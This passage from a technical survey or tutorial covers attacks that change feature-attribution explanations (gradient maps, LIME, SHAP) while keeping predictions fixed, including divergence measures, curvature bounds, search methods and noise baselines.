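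|f(x) − f(x′)| = |Σᵢ φᵢ(x) − Σᵢ φᵢ(x′)| ≤ Σᵢ |φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x′)|.

The inequality also holds for SHAP, because the average prediction on the reference data cancels in the difference. If an applicant's default probability rises from 0.55 to 0.95, the SHAP scores must change by at least 0.40 in total. A search that maximised the total change in the scores could therefore succeed just by raising the default probability of an applicant whom the model already refuses. Two inputs with equal outputs can still have very different attributions, and the test should find these cases.

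A stricter constraint is |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ τ, with a small tolerance τ such as 0.01. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) requires the outputs for all classes to stay nearly the same. Chen and colleagues state the problem with the same-class condition but limit the change in the output when they analyse how hard an attack is. Requiring both conditions is best, because an applicant close to the cut-off could cross it while the output stays within the tolerance. Adding a condition can only remove allowed inputs, so the worst case cannot become more severe. A failure found under the strict constraint is therefore also a failure under the loose one, but the reverse need not hold.

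The constraint should also apply to the quantity the attribution explains. Adding 10 to every class's pre-softmax score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so limiting the probabilities does not keep the scores from changing. In tests on several network types, Dombrowski and colleagues held the scores nearly constant, which keeps the probabilities nearly constant too.

### Choosing the divergence

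An attack on a model's prediction has clearly succeeded when the predicted label changes. Explanations have no such obvious sign, so researchers must decide how much an explanation has to change, a choice that *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) describes as more subjective. They have used at least five measures of the difference between explanations.

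| Divergence | What the search does | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k loss | lowers the combined share of the k features that originally scored highest | ignores changes of order within the top k |
| Displacement of the centre | moves the average position in the map, weighted by the scores | misses two highlighted areas that move apart in opposite directions; has no meaning for tables |
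| Target map | brings the map close to one chosen in advance | misses large changes that lead away from the target |
| Rank correlation | reduces the agreement between the two orders of all features | counts unimportant features as much as important ones |
| Squared distance | increases the sum of the squared differences between scores | misses swaps between features with similar scores |

Ghorbani and colleagues used the top-k loss, the displacement of the centre, and a version of the target map that concentrates the scores in a chosen region. They took the absolute value of each gradient entry and divided it by the total, so that the scores add up to 1. Without this step, doubling every score would count as a change even though the features' relative scores stay the same. They reported the results as rank correlations and as the number of top pixels that stay in the top group. That number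 is a poor objective because it changes only when two features swap, which gives the search no direction between swaps. The top-k loss changes smoothly, so they used it instead. Of their measures, the displacement of the centre corresponded best to the visible change in the maps.

An invented ranking shows how much the choice matters. The two changed attributions, A and B, come from small changes to the same application.

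| | Credit amount | Loan duration | Savings | Credit history | Squared distance | Top two kept | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | | | |
| A | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.0036 | 0 of 2 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.115 | 2 of 2 | 1 |

By squared distance, A is almost identical to the original, and B is 32 times as far from it. By the other two measures, B is unchanged, while A has lost both of its leading features. If a refusal notice had room for two reasons, A would replace both. But the original scores were almost tied, so their order meant little. An evaluator should therefore report the gaps between the scores along with the overlap.

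Chen and colleagues found the same disagreement in trained networks. They attacked each network twice, once to maximise the squared distance and once to push features out of the top group. For an ordinary network trained on Compas, 99.7% of the top eight features stayed in place under the first attack and 84.2% under the second, so testing only squared distance would have made the explanations look almost perfectly stable. On the ADHD graph dataset, the figures for the top 50 features were 81.1% and 45.5%. On Adult Income, the two attacks gave nearly the same figures.

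Rank correlation can conflict with the top-k count just as badly when there are many features. Suppose the first five of 100 features swap places with the next five, and each group keeps its internal order. The top five are all new, but Spearman's rank correlation is still 0.998. If instead the ten most important features stay in place and the other 90 reverse their order, the correlation falls to −0.46, although a reader shown only the top ten would see no change.

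Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* that many similarity measures are too sensitive and exaggerate the instability of text explanations. If an attack replaces "awful" with "terrible" and the new word takes the old one's place in the explanation, a measure that compares exact words counts "awful" as a lost feature. They propose giving partial credit for synonyms.

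Noppel and Wressnegger call an attack targeted if it aims for a fixed target map and untargeted if it accepts any large change. A successful targeted attack demonstrates more control over the explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues, for example, made the explanation of a dog image resemble that of a cat image. But a failed targeted attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the explanation may have moved far from the original without reaching the target, and some targets are impossible. If attributions must add up to the score, for instance, they can't all be zero unless the score is zero. An evaluator who wants to know how bad an explanation could get should therefore search for any large change.

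### Constraint or penalty

Dombrowski and colleagues replace the prediction-stability constraint with a penalty. With φᵗ as the target map and x′ as the changed input, they minimise

‖φ(x′) − φᵗ‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where f(x) here stands for the outputs for all classes. The weight γ determines how much a change in the output costs. With γ = 1, moving one output by 0.1 costs 0.01, so the search gains from such a move whenever it reduces the first term by more than 0.01. A larger γ keeps the output closer to its original value but makes it harder to change the map.

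The weights have no natural scale. In the published settings for large images, the map term has a weight of 10¹¹, probably because the scores add up to 1 over some 50,000 pixels, so their squared differences are tiny. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, reused the method and also required the original and manipulated explanations to have similar total scores.

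Ordinary gradient descent can minimise a penalty, which makes it convenient, but a penalty does not guarantee that the final input meets any limit. The formula above does not contain the size of δ. Dombrowski and colleagues checked the size of δ and the output change afterwards. All their manipulated images kept their class, and the median output change was around 0.001. Ghorbani and colleagues' search instead cuts back any pixel change that exceeds the budget and returns only inputs that keep the original class. An evaluator can search with either a penalty or hard limits, but should report the final input's largest feature change, output change and divergence so that others can judge it against fixed limits.

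### A function with a hidden ripple

A function of two features shows how an explanation can change while the output stays the same:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(100x₂), with gradient ∇f = (1, cos(100x₂)).

The table compares three inputs. The value 0.0314 is π/100, rounded, and 0.0157 is half of that.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output | Gradient | Shares of the absolute gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
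| (0, 0.0314) | 0 | (1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (−0.01, 0.0157) | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Moving x₂ from 0 to 0.0314 leaves the output unchanged but changes its slope with respect to x₂ from +1 to −1. Raising x₂ therefore increases the output according to the first explanation and decreases it according to the second. Ghorbani and colleagues' measures would not detect this reversal, because they discard the sign. Their search would instead move toward the third input, where x₂ disappears from the explanation. The sign matters in lending because a refusal notice should list only features that counted against the applicant.

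The example works because the ripple is low but steep. A term a·sin(kx) changes the output by at most a in either direction, but its slope reaches ak and its second derivative reaches ak². Here a is 0.01, ak is 1 and ak² is 100. If a were a hundred times smaller and k a hundred times larger, the slope would still swing between +1 and −1, but the output would change by at most 0.0001. The tolerance τ therefore doesn't limit how much the gradient can change, however small τ is.

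The gradient is correct for all three inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise say of their own results that the method correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each input, and that this sensitivity varies greatly. The explanation misleads readers who take the slope for the feature's overall importance. At the first input, x₁ and x₂ have equal scores, but changing x₂ can never move the output by more than 0.02, while x₁ has no such limit. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives x₂ the score 0.01 sin(100x₂), which is 0, 0 and 0.01 for the three inputs. None of these changes would be a serious failure for that method.

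### The general case

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, and it describes how the gradient changes as the input moves. For a small δ,

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ.

Replacing H with its average along the straight line from x to x + δ makes the relation exact. For the ripple, the second derivative at x₂ = 0 is −100 sin(0) = 0, so the approximation predicts no change in the slope. The average second derivative between 0 and 0.0314 is −63.7, and multiplying it by 0.0314 gives the actual change of −2.

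The output changes by

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ ∇f · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

To first order, a perturbation δ keeps the output constant if ∇f · δ = 0. This condition excludes movement along the gradient but leaves the other d − 1 directions free. For example, f = x₁ + 50x₂x₃ has the gradient (1, 0, 0) when all three features are zero. Raising x₂ to 0.02 leaves the output at 0 but changes the gradient to (1, 0, 1), so the third feature goes from having no influence to having as much as the first.

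If n is the gradient scaled to length 1, the matrix P = I − nnᵀ removes the part of δ that points along the gradient. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of δ to ε, the largest change in the gradient is, to first order, ε times the largest singular value of HP, which is the greatest factor by which HP can stretch a vector. The constraint therefore keeps the explanation stable only if H is small in directions perpendicular to the gradient.

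In high dimensions, even a stricter constraint leaves most directions free. Keeping the probabilities of all 1,000 ImageNet classes constant adds at most 999 equations, while an image can have more than 150,000 values. Requiring only that the predicted class stay the same usually excludes no directions when δ is small, because that class normally leads the others by some margin. But free directions alone do not make an explanation fragile. A linear model has just as many, but its Hessian is zero, so its gradient is the same everywhere.

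Many networks use the function relu(z) = max(0, z), so they consist of linear pieces joined at kinks. Their Hessian is zero on each piece, but the gradient jumps at the kinks. A zero Hessian at the explained input therefore does not show that the explanation is stable.

### The curvature of surfaces with equal output

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same mechanism geometrically. All inputs with the same output c form a surface S in the space of inputs, like a contour line on a map. The prediction-stability constraint keeps the changed input on S or very close to it. The gradient is always perpendicular to S, so it can turn quickly only if S bends sharply. In a direction u that has length 1 and runs along the surface, the size of the bend is

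|uᵀHu| / ‖∇f‖.

Let λ be the largest value of this expression near x. If a path on the surface connects x to x′ and d_S(x, x′) is the length of the shortest one, then

‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ λ · d_S(x, x′).

The ripple satisfies this bound. Its surfaces are wavy lines with a maximum curvature of 100. The path from the first input to the second is about 0.0382 long, compared with 0.0314 in a straight line, so the bound is 100 × 0.0382, or 3.82. The gradient, scaled to length 1, turns by a right angle, so it moves a distance of √2, or about 1.41.

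Dombrowski and colleagues then derive a limit on λ for networks that use softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), a rounded version of relu that approaches the sharp kink as β grows. They show that the Hessian's size is at most βC, where C depends only on the network's weights. Dividing by c, the smallest gradient length near x, limits the curvature to βC/c, and adding up the turns along the path gives the bound on the explanation. This bound suggests that rounding the kinks should make explanations more robust, which is the basis of one kind of repair.

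The limit on λ can be far too high to certify anything. C multiplies the sizes of the weight matrices across the layers, and for five layers that each have a size of 3, it is about 88,000. The limit is also useless where the gradient is nearly zero, which can happen when a model's probability is close to 0 or 1. It applies only to the gradient method, and only to nearby inputs that a path along the surface can reach. Still, experiments support curvature as a cause. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), explanations of networks trained to have a smaller Hessian changed less when random noise changed the input.

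A ranking can change even when curvature is low, because it also depends on the gaps between scores. If φᵢ exceeds φⱼ by h, an input change δ alters the gap by about (Hᵢ − Hⱼ) · δ, where Hᵢ is row i of the Hessian. With ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, the order can flip only if h is smaller than about ε‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖. If ε is 0.1 and the rows differ by 0.5, this bound is 0.05, so a gap of 0.02 could flip. For a gap of 0.2 to flip, the rows would have to differ by about 2.

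Chen and colleagues use a related bound to argue that reducing the Hessian is not enough. In networks trained on three tabular datasets with a penalty on the Hessian alone, 77% to 90% of the top eight features survived their ranking attack, compared with 83% to 88% without the penalty. The penalty helped more on images of handwritten digits, where the share of the top 50 pixels that survived rose from 59% to 85%.

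### Why one neuron is not enough

Ghorbani and colleagues use a single neuron to explain why high-dimensional inputs are so vulnerable. Its score is S = g(w · x), where w is a list of weights and g a curved function. The gradient is g′(w · x)w, and the Hessian is g″(w · x)wwᵀ. The relative change in feature i's score is therefore

(Hδ)ᵢ / (∇S)ᵢ = (w · δ) g″(w · x) / g′(w · x).

The search can set δ = ε sign(w), which moves every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Then w · δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If w has length 1 and d equal entries, this sum is √d. With ε = 0.01, w · δ is 0.1 for 100 features and 1 for 10,000, so the scores change much more with 10,000 features, although no feature moves further.

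But the right-hand side of the formula does not contain i, so all features change by the same factor, and dividing by the total removes that factor. Feature i's share is |wᵢ| / Σⱼ|wⱼ| for every input where the gradient is not zero. Under Ghorbani and colleagues' normalisation, the attribution therefore does not change, and none of their objectives would register a change. The growth with dimension is real for raw scores, but it does not explain how a ranking changes.

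The prediction-stability constraint also rules out the change in the raw scores. If g is strictly increasing, keeping S constant requires w · δ = 0, so the gradient does not change either. Geometrically, the surfaces of equal output have zero curvature. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that in this network the most damaging direction for the explanation is also the most damaging for the prediction.

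To separate the two, they turn to a network with a hidden layer, S = Σⱼ vⱼ g(wⱼ · x). Its gradient is a mixture of the weight lists w₁, w₂ and so on, and the change in the gradient is

Hδ = Σⱼ vⱼ g″(wⱼ · x)(wⱼ · δ)wⱼ.

Ghorbani and colleagues assume that the weight vectors are at right angles to one another. The gradient then changes most along a single vector wₖ, the one for which |vₖ g″(wₖ · x)| times the squared length of wₖ is largest. The prediction changes fastest along a weighted sum of all the vectors. They conclude that the two directions are not parallel for common choices of g.

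That conclusion is too weak for the worst-case test, which needs a move that keeps the output constant and changes the scores in unequal proportions. Two directions can be far from parallel without being at right angles, and moving along wₖ generally still changes the output. The argument also doesn't show that the features' shares change.

A network with two hidden units can give the same output at two inputs but rank the features differently. Take S = g(x₁) + g(x₂), where g is softplus with β = 1, whose slope is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the input (−0.2, 0.2), the gradient is (0.45, 0.55), so the second feature has the larger gradient component. At (0.2, −0.2), the two terms swap values, so the output is still exactly the same, 1.396, but the gradient is (0.55, 0.45) and the first feature ranks higher. This is possible because the network's surface of equal output is curved, whereas a single neuron's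 is always flat.

### Surrogates and the nested problem

For a gradient map, one pass through the network and back gives the attribution of a candidate input. A surrogate requires a new fit for every candidate x′. If β(x′) denotes the coefficients, the task for LIME is to

maximise D(β(x), β(x + δ)) over δ,

where β(x′) is the b that minimises Σᵢ wᵢ(x′)(f(xᵢ) − g_b(zᵢ(x′)))² + Ω(g_b).

Here g_b is the linear surrogate with coefficients b. The test is a nested optimisation problem. For each candidate in the outer search, an inner regression computes the explanation, using weights and coded rows that depend on the candidate. The usual limits on δ and the output apply to the outer problem.

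If each fit needs its own 5,000 probe points, a search over 1,000 candidates needs five million model queries. KernelSHAP with 1,024 subsets and 100 reference rows would need about 100 million. Each fit is also noisy, as Zhou and colleagues showed for LIME, so a search for the largest change will favour candidates whose estimates are extreme by chance. Suppose a coefficient is truly the same for all 1,000 candidates and its estimates are independent and normally distributed. On average, the highest estimate would be about 3.2 standard errors above the true value, and the search would report a change that does not exist.

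*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) finds this kind of exaggeration in an earlier study on text, which greatly overestimated LIME's instability because it used only 500 samples per explanation. It also objects to attacks that alter the top-ranked words, because altering them naturally changes the explanation. A test on text should therefore leave these words alone and compare the change in the explanation with the variation between repeated runs on the original text.

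Using the same random draws for all candidates removes much of the noise from the comparison. The evaluator should then rerun the explanations for the winning candidate and the original with new seeds, and count the change only if it persists.

For tabular data, LIME makes both the amount of computation and the noise easier to control. Standard LIME draws its probe points independently of the input being explained, so one batch of points and model outputs can be reused for every candidate. Each new candidate needs only a new regression and one model query to check its prediction.

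The bins also simplify the outer search. With the software's weights and a fixed batch of probe points, the coefficients don't change until a feature crosses a bin edge. A search that follows small improvements would therefore find none, but there are few distinct explanations to compare. If the budget allows five of an applicant's 20 features to reach one bin edge each, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of bins, including the original one. The evaluator can compute all 32 explanations and check, for each one that differs from the original, whether an application in those bins also keeps the prediction within the tolerance.

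## Searching for the worst case and reading the result

LIME's bins can reduce the worst-case test to a short list of explanations, which an evaluator can compute one by one. The gradient map of an image offers no such list, because tens of thousands of pixels can each change by many different amounts, so the evaluator has to search. Ghorbani and colleagues search as follows:

1. Start at the original input, x⁰ = x.
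2. Calculate the gradient of the divergence D with respect to the current input, and move every feature by a fixed step α in the direction that increases D: xᵖ = xᵖ⁻¹ + α · sign(∇D(x, xᵖ⁻¹)).
3. Cut back any feature that has moved further than the budget ε from its original value.
4. Repeat P times. Among all the inputs visited, return the one with the largest D that still has the original class.

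Step 2 uses only the sign of each derivative, so a pixel with little effect on D changes as much as one with a large effect. This suits a budget that limits each pixel separately. The search checks the class only in step 4, so it may pass through inputs of another class.

In this example, the search tries to reduce x₂'s share of the absolute gradient of the function with a hidden ripple, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(100x₂). That share is 0.5 at (0, 0). A search started there would never move, because the slope in x₂ is at its peak and the derivative of D is zero. The search in the table starts at x₂ = 0.002 instead, with a step of 0.005 and a budget of 0.02.

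| Step | x₂ | Share of x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.002 | 0.49 | 0.0020 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.43 | 0.0064 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.27 | 0.0093 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.11 | 0.0099 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.27 | 0.0093 |

The share would be zero at x₂ = 0.0157. The search steps over that point, turns back, and then alternates between 0.012 and 0.017 for as long as it runs. The last input may give a share further from zero than an earlier one, so the search has to keep the input whose share is closest to zero. Smaller steps would bring the share closer to zero, and several random starting points inside the budget would reduce the risk of getting stuck at the beginning.

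### Results on photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues ran 300 steps of size 0.5 on each of 512 ImageNet photographs that their network, SqueezeNet, had classified correctly. With a budget of 8, a pixel reaches its limit after 16 steps in the same direction, so the attack has many steps left to change direction. They attacked gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels. The attacks left every predicted label unchanged and did not significantly change the network's confidence. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to change.

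For comparison, they also randomly moved each pixel up or down by the full budget. For all three methods, noise of size 8 left on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. Two unrelated maps of about 50,000 pixels would share about 2%, so the noisy maps still had something in common with the originals. The searches reduced the overlap much further than the noise did. Without this comparison, though, a reader would attribute to the searches damage that random noise also causes.

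The overlap also overstates how much the noise matters to a reader of the map. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, although small areas within them were sensitive. If a high score moves to the neighbouring pixel, the overlap falls, even though nobody would notice the change.

Random noise mattered much less for influence functions, which explain a prediction by the training examples that affected it most. In tests on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, noise of about size 10 lowered the rank correlation between the original and new explanations only to 0.8. A one-step attack of size 8 left two of the top five training examples in place on average and made the two rankings practically uncorrelated. Almost all of this change therefore came from deliberately choosing the direction of the perturbation.

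### Flat, stepped and noisy landscapes

A search of this kind follows the optimisation landscape, meaning the way D varies over the inputs that the budget allows. It needs a slope to follow. For a gradient map, the chain rule gives

∇D = H · ∂D/∂φ,

where H is the Hessian of the model and ∂D/∂φ lists how D changes with each score. In a relu network, H is zero between the kinks, and so is ∇D. The landscape consists of flat plateaus, and the search has no direction to take even if a completely different explanation lies just across a kink.

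Ghorbani and colleagues solve this by replacing relu with softplus when they calculate the search direction. The attacks still work when they test the resulting images on the original network. The second derivative of softplus is βs(1 − s), with s = 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), where z is the distance from the kink. At a distance of 1, it is about 0.2 for β = 1 but only 0.0005 for β = 10. A small β therefore lets the search respond to kinks that are farther away, but it also makes the softplus network a less accurate copy of the original. An evaluator can try several values of β, since only the test on the original network counts.

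LIME's bins create plateaus too, with jumps at the bin edges. Smoothing the model does not remove these, because they come from the explainer.

Sampling adds noise to the measured divergence D. Someone without access to gradients might estimate the slope of D in one feature by explaining two inputs that differ by 0.02 in that feature and dividing the difference in D by 0.02. If the two measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.04, the estimated slope has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.04/0.02, or 2.8, which can easily exceed the slope itself. Using the same random draws for both inputs cancels much of this error.

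### How noise flatters a search

Noise also inflates the result, because the search picks the highest of many noisy measurements. This inflation grows with the number of candidates. If all candidates have the same true value and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest measurement is on average about 2.9 standard deviations above the true value for 300 candidates, about 4.2 for 50,000 and about 4.7 for 500,000.

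In an invented example, the divergence between two runs on the same input averages 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If a search tries 300 harmless changes, with new random draws for each, the highest divergence it finds is expected to be 0.06 + 2.9 × 0.02, or about 0.12. The evaluator would wrongly report that a tiny change to the input doubled the instability of the explanation. This problem affects searches against LIME or KernelSHAP, but not Ghorbani and colleagues' 300 steps, because their gradient maps involve no random draws.

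Re-scoring the winner with new seeds removes this exaggeration, but the evaluator also has to compare the new score with the variation between seeds. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures that variation by running LIME R times on the same image and averaging Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs of runs:

C = 2/(R(R − 1)) · Σ ρ(φᵃ, φᵇ), summed over all pairs a < b.

The same average can serve as a baseline for the worst-case test. Let C₀ be the average over repeated runs on the original input, C₁ the average over repeated runs on the changed input, and C₀₁ the average over all pairs with one run from each. If the change has no effect, all three are equal apart from chance. A useful summary is the gap

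G = ½(C₀ + C₁) − C₀₁.

When no scores are tied, a rank correlation is the dot product of two standardised lists of ranks. G then estimates half the squared distance between the average lists for the two inputs, so sampling noise does not systematically increase it. For example, if C₀ = 0.94, C₁ = 0.92 and C₀₁ = 0.71, G is 0.22. If the evaluator reported only the correlation of 0.71, readers might attribute the whole shortfall of 0.29 to the changed input, although about 0.07 of it comes from variation between repeated runs.

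With 20 runs per input, C₀₁ averages 400 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each run appears in 20 of them. To test G, the evaluator can shuffle the 40 explanations between the two inputs many times and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. Re-scoring the ten best candidates instead of only the winner also makes sense, because noise may have pushed the true worst case down the list. Choosing the best of those ten is another selection, so the final figure needs to be computed with new seeds.

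A baseline has to match the comparison. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports how much explanations change when a numerical feature, such as age, is divided into ranges. For LIME, the median rank correlation between the old and new explanations was at least 0.986, whereas two repeats of the unchanged condition reached only 0.944. The old and new explanations used the same seed and so shared their random draws, while the repeats used different seeds. The higher correlation is therefore not evidence that the ranges made LIME more stable, but it does show that they affected the ranking less than LIME's ordinary variation between runs.

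### Searching without gradients

Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can change an explanation with access only to the model's outputs and the explanation itself. Their method, AttaXAI, is an evolution strategy. It generates λ randomly altered copies z₁, …, z_λ of the current image x̂ by adding normal noise with standard deviation σ, gives each copy a loss L, and estimates the direction in which the loss rises:

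(1/(λσ²)) · Σ L(z_k)(z_k − x̂).

Moving the image the opposite way lowers the average loss over the cloud of copies. This average changes smoothly even where the loss of a single image is flat or jumps, so the method can handle plateaus if the cloud is wide enough to reach past their edges.

The loss combines the distance from a target map with a penalty on changes in the output. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues tested five explanation methods on four combinations of network and dataset. They used 100 random pairs of images per configuration and 50,000 queries per attack. All the attacked images kept their class. For VGG16 on ImageNet, the mean squared error between the explanation and its target fell from 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ after 10,000 queries to 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 50,000. In many runs, progress stopped after about 25,000 queries.

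Whether these errors are small depends on the scale of the maps. If the scores add up to 1 over 50,000 pixels, as the very large weight on this term suggests, the average score is 2 × 10⁻⁵. The final error then corresponds to a typical miss of 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ per pixel, more than the average score. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues observe that a smaller distance does not always make an attack look more convincing. The loss also contains no term for the distance from the original image. Between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, that distance roughly tripled while the map error fell by a third, so part of the later progress came from changing the image more.

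*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used a genetic algorithm instead. It keeps a population of 1,000 altered images, recombines pairs of them by exchanging half their pixels, randomly changes a few pixels, and repeats this 500 times. Images with higher fitness are more likely to be chosen for recombination. An image's fitness is the divergence if it keeps its class, and minus the divergence if it doesn't. Any image that keeps its class therefore ranks above any that doesn't, so the algorithm needs no penalty weight.

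They compared this search with random sampling, giving each method 500,000 images per case and averaging over 100 cases. The table shows the largest mean squared difference each method found between explanations.

| Dataset | Random sampling | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.271 | 1.549 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.589 | 42.436 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.013 | 3.204 |

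On the faces, the genetic algorithm found a difference almost 250 times as large as random sampling did. Random sampling alone would have made these explanations look very stable, because none of the half a million random changes came close to the worst case.

The two groups disagree about which method is most robust. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative components on the way back through the network. In Vitrack Tamam and colleagues' attacks, it was the hardest method to manipulate on VGG16 and MobileNet but among the easiest on Inception. Huang and colleagues found it among the least robust on MNIST, where integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did better. The two groups used different networks, and the first group's attack aimed for a fixed target while the second's accepted any large change. A published ranking of methods therefore can't replace a test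 on the model in question.

Both searches would take far more computation against LIME. With 5,000 probe points per explanation, evaluating the genetic algorithm's 500,000 candidates for one input would take 2.5 billion model queries.

### Replacing words in a text

A search on text cannot change a word by a small amount, so it replaces words with near-synonyms. Sinha and colleagues did this in 2021, in the study whose small samples exaggerated LIME's instability. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* introduces a stricter search called XAIFooler. It leaves the k most important words alone and goes through the others in an order based on how much removing each one changes the prediction. For each word, it tries replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech, and keeps one only if it makes the explanation less similar to the original explanation. The new text must also keep the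 same predicted class and a meaning close to that of the original text, and the search may replace only a limited share of the words.

XAIFooler measures similarity with rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list. In its basic form, it is

(1 − p) · Σ p^(d−1) A_d, summed over the depths d = 1, 2, 3, …

where A_d is the share of words that the two top-d lists have in common and p, between 0 and 1, determines how fast the weight falls. With p = 0.8, swapping the first two words lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.8, while swapping the tenth and eleventh lowers it by only 0.003. Lists that contain different words are no problem, which matters because every replacement removes one word and adds another.

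In one example, a patient describes a skin rash and joint pain, and the model predicts peptic ulcers. Replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moves "joint" from third place in the explanation to eleventh, but the predicted disease stays the same. A doctor who read only the top few words would no longer see the symptom.

The researchers also measured how much LIME's explanations vary when the text stays the same. For three language models and three datasets, they compared explanations generated with 1,000 to 7,000 samples with the one generated with the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82% and 84% on two of the datasets and 71.5% on IMDB film reviews, which are longer. An attack that lowered the similarity on a film review to 70% would therefore be almost no evidence that changing the text had affected the explanation.

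That baseline is somewhat biased in LIME's favor, however, because it mixes the effect of new random draws with that of a smaller sample. By the square-root rule, the difference between a run with 1,000 samples and one with 5,000 has three times the variance of the difference between two runs with 5,000. An attack that always uses 5,000 samples should be compared with repeated runs that also use 5,000. The rule for accepting replacements can also let through a word that has no real effect, if LIME happens to draw an unusual sample. Scoring the finished text with new seeds would correct for this.

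The choice of similarity measure can also exaggerate instability. Burger, Walter and colleagues later found that many measures are too sensitive, which matters especially here because the search is designed to find whatever lowers the measured similarity.

### Ten methods on medical images

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, tested ten explanation methods on eight networks and three sets of medical images. Their attack alters an image to lower the scores of the pixels that were originally most important. It takes 100 gradient steps of decreasing size and changes each pixel by at most 2/255 of the full range, a quarter of the 8/255 limit above. It returns the image that lowers these scores the most without changing the predicted class. They attacked 100 random images per method.

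They measured the similarity of the maps with SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical maps. For plain gradient maps on the convolutional networks, the average SSIM after the attack was between 0.27 and 0.45. For SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, it was between 0.62 and 0.93. On transformers, a newer type of network, the AttnLRP method scored between 0.53 and 1.00, and the LibraGrad method between 0.27 and 0.59.

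The plain gradient maps did much better on a second measure, which compares maps after averaging each one over blocks of three by three pixels. For the ResNet50 network on images of skin lesions, they scored 0.75 on this measure and 0.29 on SSIM. The attack had scrambled individual pixels in the maps but left much of the importance in the same areas. Random noise had a similar effect on the ImageNet photographs.

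Repetto and colleagues also applied ordinary image defects to the whole test set. The next table gives the SSIM for SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM++, again for ResNet50 and skin lesions. Grad-CAM++ uses a late layer of the network to produce a coarse map of important regions. Without defects, the network's accuracy was 91%.

| Change to the image | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
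| Attack | 0.53 | 0.62 | class unchanged by design |
| Lower contrast | 0.95 | 0.62 | 90% |
| JPEG compression | 0.78 | 0.61 | 77% |
| Speckle noise | 0.78 | 0.61 | 73% |

Grad-CAM++ explanations hardly change when contrast is lowered but change a great deal under attack, so a test with only ordinary defects would have missed this weakness. The rows for compression and speckle noise are less informative because the network's accuracy fell, so some of the explanations must be for a different prediction.

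SmoothGrad scores about 0.62 in all four rows. The original paper ranks it as the most robust method for convolutional networks under attack, and that may be right. But SmoothGrad adds its own random noise, so two runs on the same unchanged image might also score only about 0.62. If so, the attack had little measurable effect, and the gap between 0.62 and 1 is sampling noise, which averaging over more copies would reduce. Repeating SmoothGrad on unchanged images would show whether this is the case.

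### Average cases and worst cases

Many published robustness scores are computed from random neighbours of an input, without a search for the worst case. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) apply three explanation methods to the same neural network on five tabular datasets. To keep the neighbours plausible, they move each numerical feature about 5% of the way towards a typical case from a nearby group and occasionally copy a categorical value from that case. They discard neighbours with a different predicted class, then average the rank correlations between the original explanation and the explanations of the remaining neighbours.

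| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Bank (bank customers) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Cancer | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| White wine | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

Vascotto and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP are unstable and exclude them from the rest of their study. The low scores are a concern for anyone who uses these methods with similar settings, but their cause is unclear. LIME and KernelSHAP use random sampling, unlike DeepLIFT, and the researchers report no baseline from repeated runs on the same input. The SHAP scores are especially surprising because, in a linear model, moving a feature changes its SHAP score only by the weight times the movement, so a shift of 5% should rarely reorder the large scores. A correlation of 0.1 may reflect a strongly curved model, many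 features with scores near zero whose order is arbitrary, or too few samples. Rerunning the explainer on the unchanged inputs would test whether there were too few samples.

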